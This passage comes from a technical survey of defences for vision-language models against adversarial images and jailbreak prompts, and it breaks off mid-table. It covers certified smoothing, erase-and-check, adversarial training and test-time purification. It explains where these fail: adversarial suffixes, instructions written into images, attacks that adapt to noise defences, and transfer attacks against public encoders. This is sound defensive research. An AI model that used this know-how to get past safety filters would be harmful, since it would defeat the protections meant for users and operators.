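Seferis and colleagues do not work through this case, but it can reverse the verdict. Suppose that out of 1,000 noisy copies, 450 get harmless answers and 550 get harmful ones. The judge misses 30 per cent of the harmful answers, or 165, so it labels 615 answers harmless. Leaving sampling error aside, the procedure certifies "harmless" with a radius of 0.15, although most answers are harmful. The symmetric correction, which uses the judge's overall error rate of 16.5 per cent, makes this worse by raising the estimated harmless share to 0.67 and the radius to 0.22.

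One-sided errors matter less when the vote is nearly unanimous. If $q$ is 0.99 and the judge misses 30 per cent of harmful answers, $p$ is 0.986 and the radius falls only from 1.16 to 1.09. However, this calculation holds only if the error rate is right for the particular prompt. If the judge misses nearly all harmful answers to a prompt, $q$ will be close to 1 whatever the model writes.

Seferis and colleagues expect a strong language model to judge harm almost perfectly, but they report no measured error rate for the judge they used. According to the extended version of *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, the judge received only the answer, not the question or the image. Such a judge could rate an answer like "yes, mix the two" as harmless even if the two substances were dangerous to mix.

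### The experiment with LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested the content moderation version on LLaVA 1.6, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the judge and σ = 0.5. They used the harmful prompts of Qi and colleagues, which include a request for instructions on how to rob a bank. A certificate here means that the majority label stays "harmless" for every image within the radius.

Of the four randomly selected prompts with plotted results, one failed certification because the model gave mostly harmful answers. Smoothing can only preserve refusals the model already gives. Llama 3.2, which has stronger safety training, gave harmless answers to a larger share of the noisy copies.

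With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about 60 per cent of that with 1,000 copies and about half of that with 10,000. On four A100 graphics processors, answering took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds with 100 and 38 seconds with 1,000. The first 50 copies add almost no delay because the processors handle them in parallel. Seferis and colleagues note that this may not hold in a commercial service, where other users' queries already fill the processors.

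The paper concludes that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with little loss. But losing half the radius matters when the full radius is so small. At σ = 0.5, even 10,000 unanimous copies certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 1.60. The attack of Qi and colleagues, with its budget of 16/255, can change a 224 by 224 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 24. The certificates therefore do not cover this attack at its published strength, although the paper describes the experiment as a provable defence against it.

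An operator who trusts the judge could also use it as an ordinary filter that blocks harmful answers. The filter takes one run of each model per query and does not depend on how much the image has changed. The vote is more useful where a filter cannot identify the right answer. For example, a judge given only the word "go" cannot detect that the traffic light was red, but a certified vote guarantees that a small change to the image will not turn a majority for "stop" into a majority for "go".

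This makes robot commands a natural application, but Seferis and colleagues did not test it. A guarantee for a whole task would need a certificate at every step. If each certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence over 100 steps is about 90 per cent, and over 1,000 steps there is no useful guarantee. Stricter certificates would fix this but need more copies, and 2.8 seconds per decision is already too slow for many robots. No paper from 2026 appears to certify a complete vision-language robot policy. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) trains such policies to withstand corrupted images and instructions and reports higher task success in tests, but it does not prove robustness.

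### Toxicity margins

Li, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Retention Score*, propose a certificate based on how clearly a model's answers avoid toxic content. They use an image generator to produce variations of a picture, give each variation to the model with a set of prompts, and have a classifier estimate the probability that each answer is toxic. Each answer receives the score

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\big(0,\;P(\text{not toxic})-P(\text{toxic})\big),$$

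which is at most about 1.25. The average over all pictures and prompts is the model's score. According to their theorem, as the number of generated pictures goes to infinity, no ℓ2 change smaller than this score can make an answer toxic. A similar score for text uses paraphrases of the prompt.

The table compares the scores with the success rates of actual attacks.

| Model | Image score | Image attack success (%) | Text score | Text attack success (%) |
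|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5 | 0.207 | 46.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0 | 0.164 | 84.5 |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4 | 0.342 | 9.4 |

Higher scores go with lower attack success in both cases, but two rankings of only three models would match by chance one time in six. The relation also does not hold within LLaVA's image results, where pictures of men had the lowest score of the four groups tested (0.197) but also the lowest attack success. LLaVA was the weakest of the three models against image attacks and the strongest against text attacks, so robustness to one type of attack is a poor guide to robustness to the other.

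The method needs only a model's answers, so Li and colleagues could apply it to commercial services. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.25 with its content blocking off and 1.25 at the strictest setting, while OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 1.21. They counted blocked requests as non-toxic, so these scores partly measure the blocking.

The score is more useful for comparing models than as a guarantee. The theorem assumes infinitely many samples, but the experiments use a finite number with no confidence bound. An average can also hide a weak prompt. If one prompt scores 1.2 and another 0.1, the average is 0.65, far more than the second prompt's margin supports. For text, the radius is a distance between vectors computed by the language model BART, and it does not correspond to a number of changed words.

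### Certificates for the prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method with a much simpler proof. Attackers often add a string of nonsense to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer detects it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker adds three tokens at the end. One of the shortened versions lacks only those three tokens, so the filter also runs on the original request, and the attack fails if the filter flags that request as harmful.

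The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A prompt of 30 tokens, including the added ones, needs 21 checks if the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, 411 if the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens at any position, and about 768,000 if the attacker may scatter up to six tokens through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model trained as the filter, and measured 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 20 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

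The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 92 per cent for a filter built on Llama 2 and 100 per cent for DistilBERT on 120 test prompts. Allowing for more added tokens doesn't change this rate, but it requires more checks, and each one could reject a harmless prompt. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for up to 20 tokens added at the end, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97 per cent of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98 per cent.

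The proof covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, the original is no longer in the prompt for the filter to find. Another defence, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that attack success declines gradually, and replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on future attacks being as fragile as those already tested. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) makes the general point that such certificates do not cover attacks that do not fit the assumed pattern.

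These methods also ignore the image. A request such as "how do I make the thing in this picture?" is harmful or harmless depending on what the picture shows.

### Image and text together

Separate certificates for the image and the prompt do not guarantee robustness when an attacker changes both. Suppose a smoothed safety filter flags an input as unsafe if at least half of its noisy copies look unsafe, and 90 per cent do. The worst permitted change to the image alone might lower this share to 60 per cent, and so might the worst permitted change to the text alone. Both certificates would then be valid, but an attacker who makes both changes could push the share below half. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) found in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* that, in several test configurations, changing both the image and the text was at least as effective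 as changing only one, with smaller edits to each.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* certifies against changes to the image and the prompt together. Its method adds normal noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the prompt's tokens. As in ordinary smoothing, the worst possible classifier flags exactly those noisy inputs whose likelihood the attack reduces most. For a text-image pair, the likelihood ratio is the ratio for the text multiplied by the ratio for the image. All pairs can be ranked by this product, which gives the worst case for both attack budgets together.

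The experiment certified the "unsafe" verdict of LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images and text. The researchers built 400 examples from hateful memes whose picture and text each seemed safe alone but were unsafe together. They averaged the results over the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate. The joint method certified an average ℓ2 radius of 3.76 against an attacker who also adds one token at the end of the prompt, compared with 3.99 for image smoothing alone. It certified an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for text smoothing alone.

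The radii look large because the filter does not use a majority vote. It flags an input if more than a share τ = 0.000046 of the noisy copies looks unsafe, which is about one in 21,700. The certified radius for image changes alone is

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

where $p$ is now the share of copies that look unsafe. With σ = 1, an input whose copies split evenly gets a radius of 3.91, whereas a majority vote would give it zero. Most of the reported radius therefore probably comes from the low threshold. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced this threshold for text, acknowledges that useful certificates depend on it.

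Such a low threshold is hard to use in practice. If an attack pushes the unsafe share to just above τ, a sample of 10,000 noisy copies contains no unsafe copy about 63 per cent of the time. A 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one requires about 150,000 copies. A false alarm on one in 20,000 noisy copies is also enough to reject a harmless input.

The method certified 38 per cent of examples against an image change of 0.5 combined with three added tokens, at σ = 0.5. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost nothing, while published attacks often add about 20. If the attacker may insert or replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average certified number of changes falls to 0.33, partly because changing one or two words can turn an unsafe request into a safe one. Computing the full set of certificates for one input took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. A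 faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

### Readable text and other large edits

Seferis and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, so their certificate no longer applies if an attacker changes a single word. Erase-and-check and the joint method cover a few kinds of prompt edit, but they certify a filter's decision, not the model's answer. None of these guarantees covers rewording the whole request.

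The certificates also do not cover instructions written in an image. Drawing a word with 500 white pixels on a black background makes an ℓ2 change of about 39. To stay within a radius of 1.60, the word could differ from its background by no more than about 4 per cent of the full brightness range. The experiment with hateful memes did not test writing in images either, because the researchers first removed the text from the pictures with an image editor.

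Double masking, the defence against printed patches, might also protect against writing confined to a small area of the image if a judge sorted the answers into harmful and harmless. Masking part of an image seldom turns a harmless answer into a harmful one, so the conditions for the certificate might hold more often than for questions about small details. None of the papers above tests this combination, and it would not help against writing that covers most of the image or an attacker who supplies the whole image.

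## Adversarial training of vision-language models

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks can certify changes of at most about two brightness steps per colour value when the changes are spread over a whole image. Adversarial training targets larger changes, usually four or eight steps (4/255 or 8/255), and adds no computation to a query. However, it provides no proof of robustness, and its protection is incomplete even against known attacks. In the best-documented experiment on a complete vision-language model, an attack at 8/255 still cut the captioning score by more than half.

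### The objective and the training loop

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $t$ for a prompt and $y$ for the correct answer. The loss $\mathcal L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, summed over its tokens. Ordinary training looks for weights that make this loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has altered each image:

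$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,t,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,t,\,y)\Big].$$

Suppose the correct answer to a picture of a traffic light is "stop", and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The inner maximisation searches for a small change to the picture that raises this loss. If the change cuts the probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. At the next update, the training program searches for a new attack on the adjusted model.

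The attack is usually a few steps of PGD. Each step takes a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to find which way to change each pixel. One more forward and backward pass then updates the weights. With three PGD steps, an update therefore takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary training, and with ten, about eleven times. The factor can be somewhat higher if the vision encoder is frozen, because ordinary training can stop the backward pass before the encoder, while the attack needs gradients for the pixels.

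Unlike in certified training, a low loss here does not prove robustness, because PGD may miss the worst change.

### From hardened encoders to web-scale training

Early methods hardened only the vision encoder. TeCoA, from 2022, trains CLIP on altered images so that each one still matches the caption of its correct class. FARE, from 2024, needs neither captions nor labels. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give an altered image nearly the same vector as the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean one:

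$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The adversarially trained encoder produces vectors close to the original encoder's, so a developer can put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. Sim-CLIP, also from 2024, keeps its vectors close to CLIP's for the same reason.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that an encoder tied to CLIP's original vectors can gain only modest protection. One possible reason is that the new encoder has to reproduce the distinctions in those vectors, some of which depend on fine detail that a small change to the image can erase.

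AdvXL (2024) applies adversarial training much earlier in training. It trains an encoder on altered images from a web-scale collection of image–text pairs, using CLIP's frozen text encoder to supply the targets, and then continues on ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) combines adversarial pretraining with adversarial instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers about altered images.

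### The experiments on LLaVA

Malik and colleagues compared these approaches inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is trained in two stages. The first stage trains the projection between encoder and language model on image–text pairs. The second, instruction tuning, updates both the projection and the language model. The researchers updated the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Where they added adversarial training, they applied it only in the second stage, with three PGD steps at 4/255.

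The captioning figures below are CIDEr scores. CIDEr counts the word sequences a caption shares with several captions written by people, and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the collection. It is not a percentage and can exceed 100. The captioning figures are averages over two datasets and the question-answering figures are averages over four, with 500 images from each dataset.

The attack is an ensemble of APGD runs at 8/255. It uses several reference captions or answers for each image, sets aside the images whose score has fallen below a threshold, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision.

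| Vision encoder | Adversarial instruction tuning | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 0.3 |
| Sim-CLIP | No | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| FARE | No | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | No | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
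| AdvXL-G, web-scale training, then ImageNet | No | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web-scale training only | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web-scale training only | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The web-scale encoder AdvXLCLIP-L triples FARE's captioning score under attack and also does better on clean images. Its advantage does not come from size, since it has the same capacity as the CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders compared here. Most of the gain comes from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning adds 1.9 points on captioning and 4.3 points on question answering under attack, but lowers scores on clean images by 4.0 and 2.4 points respectively.

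FARE looks much more robust under a weaker test. With a single APGD run and one reference caption, also at 8/255, it scored 39.0 on captions instead of 13.0. The web-scale encoder with adversarial tuning scored 65.3 instead of 43.5.

Further training on ImageNet seems to do more harm than good. The H-size encoder scored 42.3 per cent on clean TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, after web-scale training alone, and 21.0 per cent after additional ImageNet training. Its score on COCO captions under attack was also lower with the ImageNet training, at 43.9 rather than 57.2. An encoder rarely needs to preserve printed words to predict ImageNet labels such as "beagle", which may explain the loss on TextVQA.

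Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images with text is the critical factor, and that scale on images alone is not enough. Their comparison does not fully support this, because the adversarially trained encoders without text learned only from ImageNet and so differ from the web-scale encoders in both the amount and kind of data. Testing a web-scale encoder trained without captions would separate these two effects.

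The same study describes a way to choose an encoder with little compute before the compute-intensive training begins. The researchers train a single linear layer to map the robust encoder's vectors onto CLIP's. They then attack images with ten steps of PGD at 1/255 and test how well the mapped vectors match the images' captions. The web-scale encoders did well on this test and the ImageNet encoders did badly, in line with their later results inside LLaVA.

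### When the encoder stays fragile

Adversarial instruction tuning made a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse on clean images and left it defenceless under attack. Malik and colleagues, who kept the encoder frozen in this experiment, describe robust visual features as a prerequisite for this kind of training. An attacker can push a fragile encoder's vectors so far that they no longer describe the picture. The language model can then lower its training loss mainly by relying less on the image and more on typical answers, which would explain the worse results on clean images.

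The evidence supports only the claim that training the projection and the language model cannot make up for a fragile encoder that stays frozen. Adversarial training does not have to start from a robust encoder. FARE starts from ordinary CLIP and gains some robustness because it trains the encoder itself.

Further training can make a robust encoder less robust. When Malik and colleagues updated AdvXLCLIP-L during adversarial instruction tuning, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean performance rose slightly. This tuning, which used three PGD steps on instruction data, is much narrower than the web-scale training that produced the encoder, and may overwrite part of what the encoder learned.

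Combining a robust encoder with an accurate one improves clean performance but loses most of the robustness. When LLaVA received the outputs of both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP, its clean score on COCO rose from 110.4 with AdvXL-G alone to 125.9, close to that of CLIP alone. Under a single APGD attack at 8/255, however, the score fell from 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone to 10.9 with the pair, because the attacker only had to mislead CLIP. In designs that use several encoders to capture more detail, one unprotected encoder can therefore cancel the protection of the others.

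### Changing only the first layers

Adversarial training usually reduces performance on clean inputs. Theorems about artificial tasks offer one explanation. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found another in how fine-tuning changes CLIP's layers. They replaced the parts of ordinary CLIP one after another with the matching parts of FARE, and measured accuracy under attack at 4/255 on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes.

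Replacing only the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 55.0 per cent. Replacing the attention part of the next block as well raised it to 80.7 per cent, and replacing the remaining layers added little. On a set of flower photographs, which FARE's training did not cover, replacing more layers gradually lowered both clean accuracy and robustness. The changes to deeper layers seem to fit the encoder to ImageNet and make it worse on other pictures.

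The robust first layer suppresses fine patterns. Suppose an attacker adds 4 brightness steps to one pixel, subtracts 4 from the next, and so on across the image. Averaging neighbouring pixels cancels the change almost completely. A change of +4 over a broad patch survives the averaging, but so do the outlines of objects.

The robust attention block's output also depends little on the image. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. They interpret this to mean that training has made the block insensitive to edges and textures that a small change can disturb, and that later layers identify what the image shows.

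Their method, R-Adapt, imitates both effects without changing any of CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly and feeds a fixed signal, called an anchor, into the first attention block. The anchor can be obtained by running a white image through ordinary CLIP, extracted from a model that has already had adversarial training, or optimised on about 2,000 attacked images. FARE, by comparison, trains on 1.28 million images. Across 16 classification datasets, Nie and colleagues report that R-Adapt beats FARE by an average of 10.8 percentage points on clean images and 4.4 under attack.

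The researchers also apply R-Adapt to LLaVA and Qwen-VL, but their main comparison is on classification, where coarse shapes are often enough. Blurring might reduce accuracy more on questions about small print. An attacker who knows the filter can also concentrate on broad changes that pass through it, so the result depends heavily on whether the test attacks account for the filter.

### Training on preferences

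Developers often tune language models on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique, called preference optimisation, to train a robust vision encoder. The model describes a clean image $x$ and an altered version $x'$. *AdPO* treats the description of the clean image, $y^+$, as preferred and the description of the altered image, $y^-$, as rejected, so the pairs need no human labels.

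Let $P_\theta$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer with the encoder in training, and $P_0$ the probability with the original encoder. The preference loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta D}\big),\qquad D=\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x,t)}{P_0(y^+\mid x,t)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x',t)}{P_0(y^-\mid x',t)},$$

with β set to 0.1. The loss falls when the good description of the clean image becomes more likely or the bad description of the altered image becomes less likely. Because the loss directly rewards good answers to clean images, it should protect clean performance.

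This loss does not directly reward a correct answer to an altered image. If the attack fails and both descriptions are the same and correct, the loss still lowers the probability of that description for the altered image. Liu and colleagues say that no update takes place when the preferred and rejected samples are indistinguishable, but this is true only if the encoder also treats the two images alike. They add a second loss that raises the probability of $y^+$ given $x'$, which counteracts the problem.

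The second loss weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. The gradient of an ordinary loss, $-\log p$, is proportional to $1/p$, so it is 90 times as large for a token with probability 0.01 as for one with probability 0.9. Multiplying by $p$ removes this difference and keeps a few unlikely tokens from dominating the update. In an ablation whose figures match the results on the VQAv2 question set at 2/255, removing the weights lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 70.0 per cent on clean images and from 52.3 to 41.1 per cent under attack.

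AdPO saves computation by training the encoder with a language model of only 450 million parameters, then moving the encoder into a larger model. The ten PGD steps run through the encoder alone, because the attack only has to push the image's vector away from its original position. The table shows the results after the encoder was moved to LLaVA-1.5-7B. AdPO and FARE both trained on image changes of up to 2/255.

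| Task and encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr), FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 25.2 | 8.2 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr), AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 |
| VQAv2 questions (%), FARE | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| VQAv2 questions (%), AdPO | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 | 22.5 | 14.9 |

Ordinary CLIP scored 115.5 and 74.5 on clean images in the same tests, so AdPO loses almost no performance on such images. Under attack, AdPO beats FARE at every perturbation size, but it still loses nearly half of its VQAv2 accuracy at 4/255.

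The two groups disagree about how robust AdPO is. Malik and colleagues tested it with their ensemble attack and found that it improves on FARE but remains similarly limited. In the AdPO study, it scored 42.5 on COCO at 8/255, which looks less limited, given that AdvXLCLIP-L without adversarial tuning scored 53.1 in Malik and colleagues' study. But scores from different studies are hard to compare. FARE scored lower on COCO in the ensemble test than in the AdPO study (17.9 against 25.2) but higher on VQAv2 (19.1 against 10.1), and the two groups trained it with different budgets. Malik and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it tests the methods under one attack, although they were comparing AdPO with a method of their own.

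### Attacks beyond the training examples

Adversarial training can also protect against attacks that use small pixel changes for other goals. Liu and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output five chosen sentences, such as "An earthquake is about to happen", using 20 images for each and a budget of 4/255. All 100 attempts succeeded against ordinary CLIP and none against AdPO. With only 100 attempts, the true success rate against AdPO could still be about 3 per cent, the rate they measured for FARE.

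The target sentences also had little to do with the pictures, and attacks succeeded far more often when the target was close to the truth. AdPO's documented failures include describing a crowd walking on a street as "playing" and calling a frisbee a plate. Such plausible errors can be the most dangerous for an operator, because the difference between a red and a green light is also a small part of a street scene.

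Robust encoders also reduce image jailbreaks. Malik and colleagues combined altered images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. At a perturbation size of 16/255, LLaVA produced toxic output 573 times with ordinary CLIP, 274 times with FARE and 196 times with the adversarially tuned web-scale model. At 128/255, half the full brightness range, the web-scale model's count rose to 261 and FARE's rose to 626, more than ordinary CLIP's 541.

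An encoder cannot make the language model refuse requests it has not learned to refuse. In a smaller jailbreak test by Liu and colleagues, a model trained with AdPO complied with 8 of 40 harmful requests both when the image was altered and when it was not. Training on pixel changes also gives no reason to expect protection from instructions written in an image, because an encoder that preserves printed text well enough for the model to answer questions about it will preserve a printed instruction just as well.

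The success of a transfer attack depends mainly on which encoder the attacker used. Images that Malik and colleagues optimised against a CLIP-based LLaVA at 8/255 cut that model's COCO score to 2.0 but left the AdvXL-G version at 109.8, close to its clean score of 110.4. Images optimised against the closely related AdvXL-H lowered the AdvXL-G version's score to 95.1, and images optimised against AdvXL-G itself lowered it to 46.6. A robust encoder therefore protects well against attackers who guess the wrong model. But the encoders in the study are public, so an attacker who knows which one a product uses can optimise images against it.

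Adversarial training can make a model more sensitive to ordinary bad weather. The researchers applied 15 kinds of image damage to COCO pictures and compared captions at the mildest and most severe levels. AdvXLCLIP-L lost a larger share of its score than ordinary CLIP under 10 of the 15. Its score fell by 61 per cent under fog, against 14 per cent for CLIP, and by 95 per cent under reduced contrast, against 31 per cent. It did better under JPEG compression, losing 3 per cent against CLIP's 11. These results fit the finding by Nie and colleagues that robust encoders rely on coarse patterns, since fog and low contrast weaken the broad differences in brightness that survive blurring. An operator of outdoor cameras would have to weigh protection from rare attackers against worse performance in common conditions.

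### Size and compute

The LLaVA experiments include only a few comparisons that show whether more computation improves robustness, and the gains are small. Moving from the L-size to the larger H-size version of the web-scale encoder raised the average captioning score under attack from 41.6 to 44.2. The larger version scored 100.0 on clean captions, close to ordinary CLIP's 100.3. Among the encoders with further ImageNet training, moving from H to the larger G raised the captioning score under attack from 32.9 to 34.4 and the question-answering score under attack from 21.3 to 22.4 per cent.

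Using more than three PGD steps during instruction tuning did not improve robustness. The attacked captioning scores were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7 with one, three and five steps, and five steps take about one and a half times as much computation per update as three. Extending adversarial training to the first stage lowered the captioning score to 42.0 and raised question answering only from 30.2 to 30.7 per cent. Replacing FARE with a web-scale encoder of the same size added almost 29 points to the attacked captioning score. The amount and kind of pretraining data therefore seem to matter more than extra attack steps, but these experiments do not vary data and compute systematically enough to yield a scaling law.

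These experiments also fall well short of frontier scale. The language model in the LLaVA experiments has 7 billion parameters, and LoRA trained only a small number of added weights. The largest Qwen3-VL model is more than 30 times as big. Liu and colleagues hardened the encoders of two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, with almost no loss on clean images, but do not give the models' sizes or the attack budget for those tests. Under attack, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 79.2 to 37.2 per cent.

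A developer could reuse a robust encoder instead of adversarially training a very large language model. The encoder would still have to match the product's image resolution and how it passes visual information to the language model. Malik and colleagues found that their web-scale encoder also improved OpenFlamingo-7B, which takes in visual information through separate attention layers. Models that use several encoder layers at once, such as Qwen3-VL, would need their own tests, because training that stabilises an encoder's final output may leave its intermediate layers easier to disturb.

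## Tests with stronger and more varied attacks

A score for empirical robustness depends on the attack as much as on the defence. When Malik and colleagues attacked a LLaVA model that used an ordinary CLIP encoder at 8/255, it answered 26.3 per cent of VQAv2 questions correctly under a single run of APGD, but none under their ensemble attack. Results for test-time defences, which alter or check the input or output during use, can be even more misleading, because the attacker may not have taken the defence into account. Operators have good reason to want these defences, since they need little or no training and some add almost no computation. Several score well in published tests, but few of those tests are strong enough to show that the protection would last.

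### How a weak test misleads

PGD changes each pixel according to the gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model processes the image. Changing a value from 98 to 99 has no effect, because both round to 96. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixels. The model is still vulnerable, since changing 103 to 105 moves the rounded value from 96 to 112. An attacker can look for such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that gradient masking of this kind gives a false sense of security.

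Random defences cause a different problem. If the defence adds fresh noise to every image, a change that works with one draw of noise may fail with the next. In 2018 Athalye and other colleagues published a remedy called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker averages the loss over $k$ random draws $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_k$ and looks for a change that works for most of them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal L(\theta;\,x+\delta+\eta_i,\,t,\,y).$$

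Each step of the attack then takes $k$ times as much computation.

In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of different attacks with no settings to tune, which makes researchers less likely to overrate a defence by accident because they tuned an attack badly. But a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every new defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) examines adaptive evaluation, in which researchers design the attack around the particular defence.

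Some signs of a weak attack are visible without any knowledge of the defence. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise as the budget grows. In Malik and colleagues' single-run test, the undefended model's score on TextVQA rose slightly, from 6.2 per cent at 4/255 to 6.5 at 8/255, and its score on VQAv2 fell only from 28.4 to 26.3. The ensemble attack brought both scores to zero, confirming that the single-run attack had missed more damaging changes.

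### Added noise

One of the simplest test-time defences is to add random noise to the image once and then run the model as usual, which takes negligible extra computation. Unlike randomized smoothing, this defence doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies, so it gives no certificate.

Malik and colleagues tested this defence on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Their attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only knowledge of what the operator does to the image. They call this setting black-box, although such access to the model is usually called white-box.

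They then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence by building EOT into the ensemble attack, with a noise range that covered the defence's. Even against this attacker, noise raised performance on captioning and question answering from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. Performance on clean images hardly fell.

Measurements of the visual features suggest why noise helps. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. In the adversarially tuned model with the web-scale encoder, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise, so there was little room for improvement. Noise also moved the features of attacked images further than those of clean images. Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks push the features into an unstable region, and that noise moves them part of the way back.

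If this is right, the protection lasts only until attackers find changes whose effect survives the noise. The noise leaves almost all of the attacker's change in the image and can only disrupt the network's response to it. Changing every value of a 336 by 336 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 18.3, whereas independent noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 typically moves it only about 0.06 along that direction.

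Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who know less. An operator can keep each random draw secret but should assume attackers may know that the system adds noise. The EOT result is better evidence than most test-time defences have, but a stronger search for stable changes could still overturn it.

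### Purification and counterattacks

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before the model processes the image. One method uses the diffusion denoising step from smoothing, without the vote or the certificate, in the hope that removing the noise also removes the attack. It runs a large extra network at least once per query. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work that applied diffusion models to jailbreak images in this way.

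Other methods correct the image's vector instead, which avoids generating a new image. Fu describes two for CLIP. CLIPure purifies the vector, and AOM uses a noisy copy of the image to find a path from the attacked vector towards a cleaner one. In Fu's comparison, with an attack budget of only 1/255, AOM reaches 51.4 per cent accuracy on attacked pet photographs and loses about two points of clean accuracy.

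Test-time counterattack (TTC) uses the attacker's own method. The defender does not know the correct label, so it searches for a small change $\delta'$ that moves the vector of the received image $x'$ as far as possible from its current position:

$$\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon'}\ \big\|\phi(x'+\delta')-\phi(x')\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder and $\varepsilon'$ is the defender's own budget. If the attack has put the vector in the wrong place, moving it away from there may restore the right answer.

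*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that TTC searches too few directions. At each step, its method, DOC, adds a random component at right angles to the gradient and carries over part of the previous step. DOC takes four gradient steps per image. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, this is equivalent to about 12 extra forward passes through the encoder, plus a few more to measure how stable the image is.

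The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets at an attack budget of 4/255. Undefended CLIP averages 61.5 per cent on clean images and close to zero under attack.

| Test | TTC (%) | DOC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 55.6 | 58.3 |
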